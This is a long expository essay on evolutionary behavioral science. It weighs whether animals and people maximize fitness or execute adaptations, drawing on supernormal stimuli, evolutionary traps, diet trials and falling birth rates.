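Even a strong correlation between wealth and reproductive success would not show that men reproduce as successfully as they could, or distinguish men who maximize fitness from men who simply like being rich. Later work among the Kipsigis suggests the latter. According to UC Davis' *For money or love*, Kipsigis parents seem to limit their births so that they can leave their sons well off, although wealth and reproductive success are still correlated.

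### Behavior that follows local conditions

Human behavioral ecologists have better evidence when a model predicts that people in different conditions will behave differently. Nettle and colleagues describe a natural experiment in rural Ethiopia, where the government began to redistribute land that families had previously passed on to their children. If siblings compete because they need the same inheritance, the competition should disappear when land is no longer inherited. In 2011 Mhairi Gibson and Eshetu Gurmu found that siblings reduced each other's chances of marrying and having children only where land was inherited.

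This is stronger evidence than a correlation between wealth and wives, because the government changed the rule and families did not choose it. But it may not be much evidence of how people decide. If a man needs land to marry and his older brothers have taken it, he will marry later whatever his psychology is.

Borgerhoff Mulder's study of the Kipsigis tests a prediction that is harder to explain in this way. Kipsigis brothers compete for their father's land, so she predicted that a father's relatives would do more to keep his children alive in richer households, where there was less reason to compete. She found this, and she also found, without having predicted it, that the mother's relatives seemed to protect children only where the father's family had too little to raise them. Families who adjusted their help to fitness would produce this pattern, but so would families with ordinary affections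 and grudges, who help when they have the means and step in when a grandchild is in need.

People can also reach good solutions through traditions that nobody designed. In Fiji, food taboos keep pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating certain fish. Joseph and Natalie Henrich found that the taboos reduce the risk of fish poisoning by 30 percent during pregnancy and 60 percent during breastfeeding. Nettle and colleagues conclude that researchers can usually treat culture as one more mechanism and set it aside at first. They add that some Fijian taboos have no such benefit, and that explaining why those persist requires knowing how people learn from each other.

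### How new is the modern world?

Alexander answers the objection that modern conditions differ from ancestral ones by arguing that the difference is smaller than it looks. He thinks the human mind evolved mainly to deal with other people, and that the problems of allies, rivals, reputations and deception have changed much less in the last several thousand years than tools and food have. The details of these problems are always new, because other people keep changing their tactics. He therefore proposes that consciousness evolved to prepare people for new social situations by letting them imagine what might happen and, through language, learn what others have imagined.

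Sear, Lawson and Dickins (2007), in *Synthesis in the human evolutionary behavioural sciences*, point out that early humans and their relatives had already spread over a wide range of habitats during the Pleistocene, and that people have continued to evolve since. If ancestors often met changed conditions, selection would have favored the ability to adjust to change. But this is a reason to expect people to cope well only with the kinds of change their ancestors met.

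Another reply is that people change their surroundings to suit themselves. Laland and Brown (2006) build on the idea of niche construction, in which organisms alter the environments that then select among them. Termites, for example, build mounds whose thick walls even out the temperature. People who heat their houses likewise make a cold country more like the warm places where their ancestors lived. This counts against the assumption that anything recent must be foreign to human adaptations, although people also build things, such as sweet shops, that suit their tastes better than their fitness.

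*Darwin in Mind* (2011) cites human population growth as a sign that people often behave adaptively in environments they have made themselves, though Tooby and Cosmides had earlier credited most of that growth to food production and public health. The book's more useful suggestion is to measure how often behavior is adaptive now, across many traits and populations.

These replies all rest on a practical point. Where conditions resemble the past, a mechanism that adjusts behavior well enough will look just like a maximizer, as with the squirrels that adopt orphans. The bird at the berry bush could follow the marginal value theorem closely by leaving whenever it has gone a certain time without finding a berry, provided that time suits the area. Nettle and colleagues argue that where behavior matches the predicted optimum, its function can be explained without knowing the mechanism. The mechanism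 becomes critical only when behavior departs systematically from the prediction.

### Toward a truce

The two sides began to move closer during the debate. In 1990 Turke accepted much of the case for studying adaptations, and treated a match between behavior and fitness as a starting point for finding them. Tooby and Cosmides called his approach a hybrid and complained that in practice he ended up closer to the other camp. The anthropologist Jerome Barkow had criticized some early studies of human adaptiveness for neglecting psychology, but saw the two kinds of research as parts of one project. In 1992 he joined Cosmides and Tooby in editing *The Adapted Mind*, which contains their chapter on adaptation-executers.

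In 2001 three human behavioral ecologists, Smith, Borgerhoff Mulder and Hill, wrote in *Controversies in the evolutionary social sciences* of "considerable complementarity" between the two approaches, though they saw substantial differences in theory and method. Sear and colleagues go further and argue that most of the dispute came from misreading. Behavioral ecologists leave mechanisms aside, so their work doesn't depend on whether the mind has many specialized ones. A universal human nature is also compatible with varied behavior. Everyone has a memory for skills, for example, but one person uses it to make a canoe and another to make a dinghy.

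Sear and colleagues also deny that behavioral ecologists think all behavior suits its present environment. As evidence, they note that most of the research had been on traditional societies. But when Nettle and colleagues, including Sear and Lawson, reviewed 369 studies from 2000 to 2011, they found that the share with data from industrialized populations had risen from 29 percent in the first three years to 43 percent in the last three.

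In the same review, Nettle and colleagues still expect people to be close to optimal across many environments, and they describe human flexibility as serving "genetic fitness maximization." But they concede that nobody can explain the low birth rates of industrial societies without some kind of maladaptation or mismatch with past conditions. Gillian Brown titled her commentary on the review *Why mechanisms shouldn't be ignored* (2013). Brown and Richerson (2014) still thought it useful to distinguish the approaches by their assumptions, while agreeing that they overlap and complement each other.

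Some researchers now test the flexible view by experiment. *Partner preferences for resources adapt to income and gender economic inequality* (2026) describes a study that manipulated personal income and the economic gap between men and women, two conditions that cross-country surveys cannot easily separate from other influences. As the title indicates, people's preferences for a partner with resources shifted with these conditions. This supports flexibility, but stated preferences do not measure how many children people have.

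### Conditions without precedent

Evidence from places that resemble the past therefore cannot decide between the two views. Alexander distinguishes two kinds of novelty, which helps show where the evidence must come from. A situation can be unprecedented but within the range that a species has long dealt with, as most new quarrels and alliances are, or it can lie outside that range.

Outside that range, as with cheap sugar, an adaptation-executer should keep responding to the old cues, while a fitness-maximizer should stop responding to cues that no longer correlate with fitness, at least after it has had time to learn. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to show that the behavior lowers fitness and that the animal had a better option available.

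## Artificial stimuli and altered environments

An experimenter can create such a choice by presenting an animal with a natural object and an artificial substitute. The Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen did this in the 1940s with newly hatched herring gulls. An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip. When a chick pecks at the bill, the parent brings up half-digested food for it to eat.

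### A red rod and a gull's bill

In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported experiments on what makes a gull chick peck. They held cardboard models of a gull's head in front of a chick, moved each one slightly, and counted the pecks, changing one feature at a time to find out which mattered. The head itself made little difference, since chicks pecked just as readily at a head of the wrong shape or at a bill with no head. But a bill longer and thinner than any real gull's drew more pecks than a normal one. A thin red rod with three white bands near its tip, which looks very little like a gull, drew about a quarter more pecks than an accurate plaster head.

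The rod is an example of a supernormal stimulus, an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one the response evolved for. The rod never gave any chick food, and a chick that could recognize its parents or judge where food was likely to come from would have had no reason to prefer it. The preference is good evidence that the chick responds to a few simple cues, but not that the response does any harm, because pecking at a stick for half a minute takes almost none of a chick's time or energy.

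The caption in Macmillan's *Releasing a Fixed Action Pattern*, from a biology textbook, calls the red dot "the critical component" that sets off the pecking. But *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that in the data Tinbergen published in 1948, chicks pecked more at a model with a black spot than at one with a red spot. Tinbergen had presented the red-spotted model more often than any other, and he later decided that the chicks had grown tired of it.

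Instead of repeating the experiment properly, he ran a different one, according to a news report reproduced on the photo blog *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*. He showed chicks red and black spots equally often, found that they preferred red, and used this result to correct the original figures. He explained the correction at first but did not mention it in his books of 1951 and 1953, and readers took the adjusted figures for raw data.

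Ten Cate and colleagues ran the experiment both ways, using replicas of the original models. When they presented the red spot more often than the others, it was not the chicks' favorite. When they presented all the models equally often, red was the favorite and the order of the others did not change. Tinbergen was right about red and about why his first experiment had gone wrong, but readers of his books could not have known that he had been guessing.

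### Which part of the rod works?

Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested the rod on a close relative of the herring gull. The chicks in the main tests hatched in an incubator, so they had never seen an adult's bill. In the first test, 31 chicks pecked at the rod an average of 21.7 times in 30 seconds, compared with 17.1 times at a flat model of a gull's head in profile.

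Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the rod works because it resembles the bill as a chick first sees it, from below, where the bill looks narrow and its red spot looks long. Ross-Smith therefore included a model of a head seen from below. It drew 16.2 pecks, no better than the ordinary profile, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation.

Ross-Smith then gave an ordinary model head one feature of the rod at a time, with these results for 22 chicks:

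| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a very thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a bill twice as long | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill and a yellow spot | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes over the spot | 17.1 |
| Red rod with three white stripes | 20.9 |

The gains from the four separate features add up to almost 11 pecks, close to the rod's 10.5-peck advantage over the ordinary head, so the chicks seem to respond to each feature more or less independently. The white stripes, which no large gull has on its bill, accounted for most of the gain.

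Ross-Smith suggests that the rod resembles food. Gulls feed their youngest chicks a lot of soft prey, including reddish, segmented worms, and in separate experiments chicks tended to choose food that was thin, red or striped. In an earlier study of another species, chicks gave peeping calls to model heads but stayed mostly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them. If Ross-Smith is right, the chick pecks at the rod much as it would at a worm, rather than responding to it as an exaggerated parent's bill, as textbooks describe. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system is wired.

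The size of the effect also depends on the circumstances. In another of Ross-Smith's experiments, the rod drew 22.0 pecks and the ordinary head 20.1, too small a difference to be reliable. Most of the other models in that experiment had at least three of the rod's features, which may have excited the chicks into pecking at everything. Laughing gull chicks do not show the preference for a long, thin bill. In Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962), nine chicks pecked at such a bill 20.7 times a minute, compared with 26.8 for a normal one. That difference could be chance, but it isn't evidence for a supernormal effect.

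Chicks also learn. Among chicks that Ross-Smith took from their nests, the heavier ones, which were probably older, pecked less at flat models and more at realistic heads. A wild chick probably relies entirely on the cues it was born with for only a short time.

### Eggs, bottles and asphalt

Tinbergen found a stronger preference for exaggeration in oystercatchers. These shorebirds normally lay three eggs but preferred to sit on a clutch of five. When he offered them their own egg, a gull's larger egg, and a model twice as long as the gull's egg, most chose the model, although they could hardly sit on it.

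People sometimes create artificial stimuli by accident. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia that tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, like the female beetle, and had a band of small bumps that reflected light much as her wing covers do. When Gwynne and Rentz put out four bottles, two attracted beetles within half an hour. They saw six males mount bottles in all, and none left until someone removed it, including one that ants were biting. Six beetles is a small number, but the behavior clearly works against reproduction, because a male on a bottle is not mating with a female.

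The evidence is better for insects that breed in water. Light reflected off water is horizontally polarized, meaning its waves vibrate mostly from side to side, and insects such as mayflies use this cue to find water. According to *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Horváth, 2018), light reflected from natural water is 30 to 80 percent polarized, while light from asphalt, black cars and glass buildings can be 80 to 100 percent polarized. Many insects prefer these surfaces to water and lay their eggs on them. The eggs never hatch, and the adults usually die without another chance to breed.

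This is an evolutionary trap, a changed environment in which an old cue misleads an animal into preferring the option that lowers its fitness. The mayflies had a better option nearby but lost their offspring by choosing the worse one. The stronger as-if claim, that animals do what is best for their fitness in whatever circumstances they meet, is false of them. An individual mayfly also cannot learn to do better, because it does not live long enough to see that its eggs have failed.

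The cue is less clear at night. Robertson and Horváth placed trays of salad oil under three types of lamp beside five tributaries of the Hudson River. Black trays polarized the lamplight strongly and white trays weakly. The trays caught almost 76,000 aquatic insects. Most of the aquatic families they analyzed chose among the lamps by the color of the unpolarized light, and only the midges also responded to color in the polarized light. Lamps may therefore attract many of these insects to a road at night whether or not it looks like water.

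Biologists often use the broader word mismatch for the gap between the conditions that shaped a trait and those in which the animal now lives. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defines it as a change in the environment that prevents a trait from producing the effect it was selected for, or makes it worse at doing so. By this definition, mismatch can be good for an animal. Mice that live in a place without cats are better off, even though their adaptations for escaping cats do nothing there. Showing that an environment is new, or that a trait has stopped doing its job, is therefore not by itself evidence of a trap.

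### How a preference can overshoot

Selection can leave a bird with a preference for eggs too big to sit on because it acts only on choices that animals actually face. If no oystercatcher ever came across a giant egg, a bird that would have chosen one did just as well as a bird that wouldn't.

This explains why selection did not remove the preference, but not why it should lean toward exaggeration in the first place. One explanation is that animals have to avoid some things as well as approach others. Imagine a ground-nesting bird that rolls stray eggs back into its nest. On some scale of size, its eggs measure 5 and the round stones near its nest measure 3. Selection favors birds that roll eggs and ignore stones. Suppose that the bird's attraction to an object is greatest at the size of an egg and falls off on either side, and that its reluctance is greatest at the size of a stone and falls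 off in the same way. If the bird's response R to an object of size x is its attraction minus its reluctance, then with made-up but reasonable numbers,

R(x) = 10·e^(−(x−5)²/8) − 6·e^(−(x−3)²/8)

which gives:

| Size of object | 3 (stone) | 4 | 5 (egg) | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 6.1 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Reluctance | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
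| Response | 0.1 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 3.0 |

The bird responds most strongly to an object of size 6, which is larger than any egg its ancestors saw. At size 5, the object's resemblance to a stone still slightly puts the bird off. At size 6, that reluctance is nearly halved, while the attraction is only about an eighth weaker. By size 8, the bird has lost more than half its interest. Ross-Smith found a similar rise and fall as the red rod got wider, with chicks pecking 13.3 times at a rod 1 millimeter wide, 18.6 times at 3 millimeters, and 15.7 times at 12.

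The psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed this kind of subtraction in 1937 to explain learned preferences, and later experiments confirmed that animals behave this way. In 1959 Harley Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at 550-nanometer light but not for pecking at light of a slightly longer wavelength. They then pecked most at wavelengths shorter than 550 nanometers. Some researchers believe that supernormal stimuli and these learned preferences have the same basis, but a shared pattern doesn't prove a shared mechanism. Hanson's pigeons learned their preference, while a newly hatched chick inherits its preference.

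Preferences can also be biased in one direction because mistakes in that direction do less harm. Imagine an animal that does best with 5 units of stored fat for the winter but misjudges its store by one unit, too high or too low equally often. Each unit of shortage lowers its fitness by 6, and each unit of excess lowers it by 1. If it aims for 5, it ends up with 4 or 6 equally often and loses an average of 3.5. If it aims for 6, it ends up with 5 or 7 and loses an average of only 1. Selection should therefore favor animals that aim for more than the ideal amount. If the environment then changes so that shortages never happen, the animals will keep storing too much for no benefit.

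An animal that chooses the largest object available isn't necessarily making a mistake, though. Bose, Windorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, studied a small African fish that lives and breeds in empty snail shells. They printed plastic shells in seven sizes and let fish choose among them for 20 hours at a time. The fish preferred shells that were enlarged or lengthened or that had wider openings, and their preference kept rising with size. But the longest replicas were about 61 millimeters, and the longest of 113 shells collected from the lake was 60. Within this range, choosing the biggest shell may well be the right decision, since a longer shell lets a fish retreat further from predators. The experiment didn't test whether the fish would also prefer shells much larger than those in the lake.

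### Cases that don't fit

Parasitic birds provide a natural example of exaggerated stimuli. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the cuckoo chick removes the other eggs or chicks and then calls intensely for food. In reed warbler nests, a single cuckoo chick's calls stimulate the foster parents as much as a whole brood of their own would. One might expect such a call to work on any small bird with chicks to feed.

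Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, tested how cuckoo chicks' begging calls affect feeding by barn swallows in northeastern China, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts. Over three breeding seasons, they fixed a speaker beside about 90 nests and filmed how often the parents brought food during an hour each of silence, swallow chicks' calls, and calls from cuckoo chicks raised by warblers. In the last season they added calls from a cuckoo chick raised by swallows. Male swallows brought food less often during either kind of cuckoo call than during silence or the swallow calls. Females did so only during the calls of the warbler-raised cuckoos.

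The experiment has some weaknesses. The hour of silence always came first, so the swallows may have become wary of the speaker. Wariness can't explain why they fed their chicks less during cuckoo calls than during swallow calls, since Tian and colleagues played those in random order. But the cuckoo recordings were about 3.5 to 6 decibels quieter than the swallow recordings. All the recordings of swallow-raised cuckoos also came from one chick, taped on a phone. And the swallows still had their own chicks in the nest, whereas a real cuckoo would have been alone.

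The results do not suggest that the cuckoo's call works on every bird. Cuckoos seem to have evolved to exploit the particular responses of their usual hosts. The calls of other parasites may work on more species. When researchers played the calls of shiny cowbird chicks to house wrens, which are cowbird hosts, and to great tits, which are not, both species fed their young more often.

Some suspected traps turn out not to be traps when researchers test the animal's preferences. The snail kite, an endangered bird of prey in Florida, used to eat almost only one native species of snail. A larger South American snail has since spread through its wetlands, and the kites eat many of them. Biologists suspected a trap because large snails are awkward to handle, and young kites in particular may use more energy on them than is worthwhile.

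Wilcox and Fletcher (2016), in *Experimental Test of Preferences for an Invasive Prey by an Endangered Predator*, put a tray of native snails and a tray of exotic ones near perches where kites feed. In 25 trials, kites chose a native snail first 13 times and an exotic one 12 times. They generally chose medium-sized snails, about as big as a large native one. They probably eat so many exotic snails because those snails are abundant. With only 25 trials, the kites could still have a modest preference either way, but there is no sign of the strong attraction that a trap would require. The kite population grew after the exotic snail spread, so the invasion may even have helped them.

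A real trap may also weaken over time. Artificial lights attract moths, which die there or waste time and energy circling. In 2016 Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert reported on more than 1,000 small ermine moths, which they had collected as larvae from places that were bright or dark at night and raised under the same conditions. Moths from the bright places were about 30 percent less likely to fly to a lamp. Since the moths were raised alike, selection had most likely changed the populations, although conditions before the larvae were collected could have had some effect.

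The moths' reduced flight toward light is what we should expect of adaptation-executers, since it could evolve without any moth working out that lamps were bad for it. These moths may also fly less in general, and so find fewer flowers and mates.

### What people eat

Modern food is the best-known supposed trap for people. The taste for sugar is the usual example, but experiments on whole diets give a more complicated picture. Many of them concern ultra-processed food, which manufacturers make largely from industrial ingredients such as modified starches, protein extracts, flavorings and emulsifiers.

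In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published the first tightly controlled trial of ultra-processed diets. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks. They ate ultra-processed meals for two weeks and unprocessed meals for the other two, in random order, and could eat as much as they wanted. The researchers matched the two sets of meals for the calories, sugar, fat, fiber and salt on offer. People ate about 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, while they lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed diet.

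The trial shows that the kind of food caused people to eat more, because the same people ate both diets and could not choose between them. Participants rated the ultra-processed meals as no more pleasant than the unprocessed ones, which does not fit the simplest version of the supernormal-stimulus explanation, that people overeat because modern food tastes irresistibly good. They also lost weight on the unprocessed diet despite being offered more food than they needed, so people do not eat all they can whenever food is plentiful.

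A better explanation is that the cues that normally stop people eating worked less well. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the food, excluding drinks, had almost twice as many calories per gram. Fullness depends partly on a meal's bulk and on gut signals that take time to arrive. When nearly all food was bulky and took a while to chew, these cues would have tracked calories reasonably well. In a small Japanese trial published in 2024, nine men ate about 800 more calories a day on ultra-processed food than on unprocessed food, and chewed less.

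Appetite may also depend on protein. The biologists Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer proposed in 2005 that people tend to eat until they have had enough protein, whatever else comes with it. Someone who needs 360 calories of protein a day would get it from 2,400 calories of food that is 15 percent protein, but would need 3,000 calories if the food were 12 percent protein. In Hall's trial, people ate almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets, and all the extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat. Hall and colleagues estimated that this mechanism could explain at most about half of the difference in calorie intake.

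A longer trial suggests that processing matters less when the food is otherwise healthy. In 2025 Samuel Dicken and colleagues in England reported on 55 overweight adults who ate at home for eight weeks on each of two diets, with a break in between. One diet was ultra-processed and the other minimally processed, and both followed British government guidelines for healthy eating. People lost 2.06 percent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 percent on the ultra-processed one. Both diets were probably healthier than what the participants had been eating before. The difference was real but modest, and these results don't suggest that ultra-processed food as such makes people unable to stop eating.

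The two trials are good evidence that appetite responds to features of food, such as bulk and texture, that no longer track calories as they used to. A person who ate to maximize fitness would presumably correct for this after a few weeks of gaining weight, but the participants in Hall's trial did not have that long. Neither trial tests whether people prefer the food that is worse for them. Americans get more than half of their calories from ultra-processed food, but it is also cheap, convenient and everywhere, and the snail kites show that what an animal eats most is not necessarily what it prefers.

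Neither trial measured fitness, and a kilogram gained in two weeks provides almost no information about it. Severe obesity can reduce fertility, but it takes years to develop. In countries where people eat this way, contraception affects the number of children they have far more than diet does.

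## Contraception and falling birth rates

Modern contraceptives have weakened the link between having sex and having children. Someone who cared only about spreading their genes would rarely want to use them, except perhaps to space births, but someone with an inherited desire for sex might use them for decades, as many couples in rich countries do. Writers who deny that people maximize fitness cite the resulting small families more often than any other evidence from humans.

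### How far births have fallen

Americans had 3,606,400 babies in 2025, 1 percent fewer than in 2024, according to *Births* (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026), a report from the US National Center for Health Statistics. That is 53.1 births for every 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. Demographers usually compare countries by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if a single year's birth rates applied throughout her childbearing years. The American rate was 1.57 in 2025, a record low, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation published in To Vima. The European Union's rate was 1.34 in 2024, its lowest since 2001, according to official figures in Cyprus Mail's *EU birth rates fall to lowest level since 2001* (2026).

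A rich country needs a fertility rate of about 2.1 children per woman to keep its population steady without immigration. The world average was almost 5 in 1950 and is now about 2.2. In August 2026, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argued that the global rate has probably just fallen below replacement level for the first time (IntelliNews, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). The United Nations expects this in about two decades.

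When women are postponing births, these rates understate how many children they will eventually have. American women who recently finished having children had about two each.

The long decline is part of the demographic transition, in which death rates and then birth rates fall as a country develops. Women typically go from having more than five children to fewer than three. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, date the start of the decline to between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe and North America. Much of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East followed between 1965 and 1985. Since about 1970, women in rich countries have also been having their first child later, often at around 30.

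### Vining's problem

Low birth rates are puzzling if people maximize fitness, because people who could raise five or six children choose to have one or two, although neighbors who have more will leave more copies of their genes. Even larger families are feasible. Around 1950, married women among the Hutterites, a religious community of farmers in North America, had more than ten children on average. A shrinking population does not in itself conflict with the claim that people maximize fitness. Human numbers barely grew for most of prehistory, so the average person must have had only about two children who survived to have children of their own.

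The demographer Daniel Vining made the puzzle famous in *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), where he called it the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of social behavior as a product of evolution. Wealthier men tend to have more children in small-scale societies, but Vining found that in modern cities, people with more wealth, success or measured aptitude had fewer. The exceptions were people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, and Vining complained that sociobiologists mostly cited those people.

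The reversal is less general than Vining thought, at least for men. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers to account for family background. Men in the lowest category of cognitive ability had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest category had 0.14 more. But this does little to solve Vining's problem, because men in the highest category could presumably have supported several more children than average.

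### Fewer children, more grandchildren?

Having fewer children could still be the better way to spread genes if each child did much better. A bird that lays too many eggs can't feed all its chicks, and many species lay about as many eggs as will produce the most surviving young. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* tested for a similar trade-off in people, using Finnish church registers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries covering three generations. Among landless families, each additional child added less to the mother's eventual number of descendants, because children from large families were less likely to survive and have families of their own. This decline did not appear among landowning families.

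Several researchers built models in which small modern families increase fitness in the same way after enough generations. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that many early studies of low fertility were theoretical exercises of this kind rather than studies of what people did.

In the models, a smaller family can match the fitness of a larger one only under demanding conditions. If people have two children on average, a woman with four will have eight grandchildren, and a woman with two can match her only if each of her children has four.

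In 1995, Kaplan and his colleagues tested whether small families maximize fitness, using data from 7,107 men they had interviewed in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993. The men with the most children also had the most grandchildren, whereas the hypothesis predicted that men with a moderate number of children would. Children from small families got more schooling and earned more, but they did not have more children themselves.

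Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, could follow families for much longer. They began with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find all their descendants up to the end of 2009. Many of the youngest descendants had not finished having children, or had not started. Goodman and colleagues therefore estimated each person's fitness as

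F = Σ rᵢ · vᵢ

The sum is over the person's descendants, where rᵢ is the person's relatedness to descendant i (½ for a child, ¼ for a grandchild and so on) and vᵢ is the expected number of further children for a Swede of that descendant's age, sex and family size. For example, a granddaughter expected to have one more child adds ¼.

People from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher, and family incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, than people from families of seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university. Some of this advantage passed to the next two generations, though it shrank over time, and families that were already well off gained the most.

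In the study, estimated fitness rose linearly with the number of children a person had, even among the largest families, and so did the number of grandchildren. People had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have maximized fitness.

People who have many children may already have been healthier or better supported, so these results may overstate what another couple would gain from an extra child. Biologists avoid this problem in birds by adding eggs to some nests and removing them from others. Researchers can't do that with families, but the bias would have to be enormous to make a relationship that peaks at about two children look like a straight upward line.

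A harder objection to answer is that wealth may improve descendants' survival only in rare disasters. In 1999 James Boone and Karen Kessler suggested that high-status families survive famines and other crises that wipe out poorer ones, so that having fewer children to gain status leaves more descendants in the very long run. The Uppsala records offer no test of this, since Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had no famine in those years. But when a disaster came, a couple with four children would have about twice as many descendants as a couple with two. The smaller family's descendants would need to be more than twice as likely to survive it, and the advantages Goodman and colleagues measured were too small, and faded too quickly, to make that plausible.

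Help to relatives cannot make up the difference either. Nieces and nephews are half as closely related to a person as that person's own children, so the help would have to produce more than two additional nieces or nephews for each child given up. In most families, the person's brothers and sisters are also having few children.

### Status and sex without children

If contraception has separated sex from reproduction, men of higher status should still have more sex, even if they no longer have more children. Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, tested this in a representative sample of French-Canadian men. Men of higher status had no more children than other men. Pérusse then used the men's reports of how often they had sex to estimate how many children they could have fathered. Status accounted for as much as 62 percent of the variation in this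 estimate, and Pérusse concluded that contraception and monogamy had broken the link between status and actual number of children.

The men pursue status, status brings sex, and they stay interested in both even when they have no children, as we would expect of adaptation-executers.

However, the result's direction is more believable than its size, and 62 percent is suspiciously high. The figure for actual reproductive success in von Rueden and Jaeggi's non-industrial societies was about 4 percent. Potential children are not the same as actual ones, but a gap that large suggests that the estimate is too favorable to high-status men. The data come from men's own accounts of their sex lives, and some of them may have exaggerated. Pérusse's conclusion also assumes that men would have had as much sex without contraception, but some of their partners would surely have been more cautious.

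### Births fell before the pill

Contraception explains how people avoid having children better than it explains why they want fewer. In France, the fall in birth rates was well under way by 1830, as the Washington Free Beacon's *Fewer Kids?* recounts, before industry had transformed the economy and more than a century before the contraceptive pill. Birth rates were also falling in most of Europe before 1920. Couples abstained from sex or used withdrawal, which the Book of Genesis mentions. If people had been able to limit their families for thousands of years, something other than technology must have led them to do so on such a scale in the nineteenth century.

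*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016) compares the main evolutionary explanations, of which adaptive lag is the simplest account of why people use contraception. On this account, selection never shaped people to choose a family size, because a desire for sex and affection for the resulting babies were enough. This predicts that births should fall wherever contraceptives become cheap and reliable, while sexual desire stays the same. The prediction fits Pérusse's findings and the United States after about 1960, when the birth rate fell from its postwar peak to below replacement in about fifteen years. It doesn't explain the decline in nineteenth-century France, which began before such contraceptives were available.

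Kaplan and colleagues instead explain falling birth rates by how parents invest in children. Among foragers, almost all wealth is food. A well-fed woman conceives again sooner, and a woman who breastfeeds for longer conceives later, so extra food leads to extra children without anyone planning a family. Parents only have to judge how long to feed and teach each child, and Kaplan and colleagues think selection made them sensitive to how much children benefit from skills. Modern wealth is money and property, which the body does not convert into children. Meanwhile, wages came to depend on schooling, so parents spent more on each child.

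If a couple's resources are fixed, the number of children they can raise is those resources divided by the amount each child receives. A couple with 12 units can raise six children at 2 units each, but only two at 6 units each. Falling child mortality similarly reduced the number of births a couple could support, because more of the children born lived long enough to need the full investment.

This theory predicts that children from small families will be richer without having more children of their own, as in Albuquerque and Uppsala. The Albuquerque results are slightly weaker support, because Kaplan and colleagues had done some of their analyses before they formed the hypotheses. The theory also predicts that births should fall first among rich and educated people, whose children gain most from schooling. Yet *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data*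 reports that in one rural part of Spain, short parents, who tended to be poorer, were more likely to stop having children early. They may have stopped simply because money was tight. Children in families that stopped early did grow taller on average, so even there parents faced a trade-off between the number of children and the investment in each.

The Darwinian anthropologist Paul Turke suggested a different mechanism in 1989, in which people judge how many children they can raise partly by how many relatives are around to help. Modern couples often live far from their families, so they would feel short of support however much money they have. If he is right, couples who live near their relatives should have more children than equally wealthy couples who don't.

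Another explanation is that people copy small families from one another. Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg treat the French decline as an innovation that spread from early adopters to imitators. They found that it reached regions sooner where the local language was closer to French. The investment theory does not obviously predict that pattern, since the returns to schooling do not depend on how close the local language is to French.

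Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had proposed in 1985 how such a habit could spread even though it lowers fitness. People who spend their youth in education and then win prestigious positions tend to have few children. They also become teachers, officials and employers, and others imitate them. Unlike genes, which pass only from parent to child, a habit can spread through people who have no children. Alexander's rule of copying successful people then lowers fitness instead of raising it, because those people no longer have the most children.

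Copying explains the spread of small families better than it explains why they began in France, or why people were ready to adopt them. The explanations can also be true together. Parents might first limit their families because educated children earn more, neighbors might copy them, and the pill might make limiting births easy for everyone. People don't adjust their number of children to maximize their fitness in present conditions in any of these accounts.

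### Selection on family size today

If some people are genetically disposed to have more children than others, their genes will become more common, and birth rates could eventually recover. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (2013) makes this argument with a genetic model, and proposes that a rise in birth rates in rich countries at the time began a return to above-replacement levels.

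The speed depends on heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes. Children come disproportionately from large families. If half of all women have one child and half have three, the average woman has two, but the average child's mother has 2.5. In general, when women have m children on average with a variance of V, the average child's mother has V/m more than that. The standard formula for a response to selection then gives the rise R in one generation, where h² is heritability:

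R = h² · V/m

With a mean and variance of 1.6 and a heritability of 0.1, R is 0.1 of a child. A population would need five generations, or about 150 years, to go from 1.6 to 2.1. If heritability were 0.3, it would need fewer than two generations. Both calculations assume that the same genes affect men and women in the same way, and that nothing else changes.

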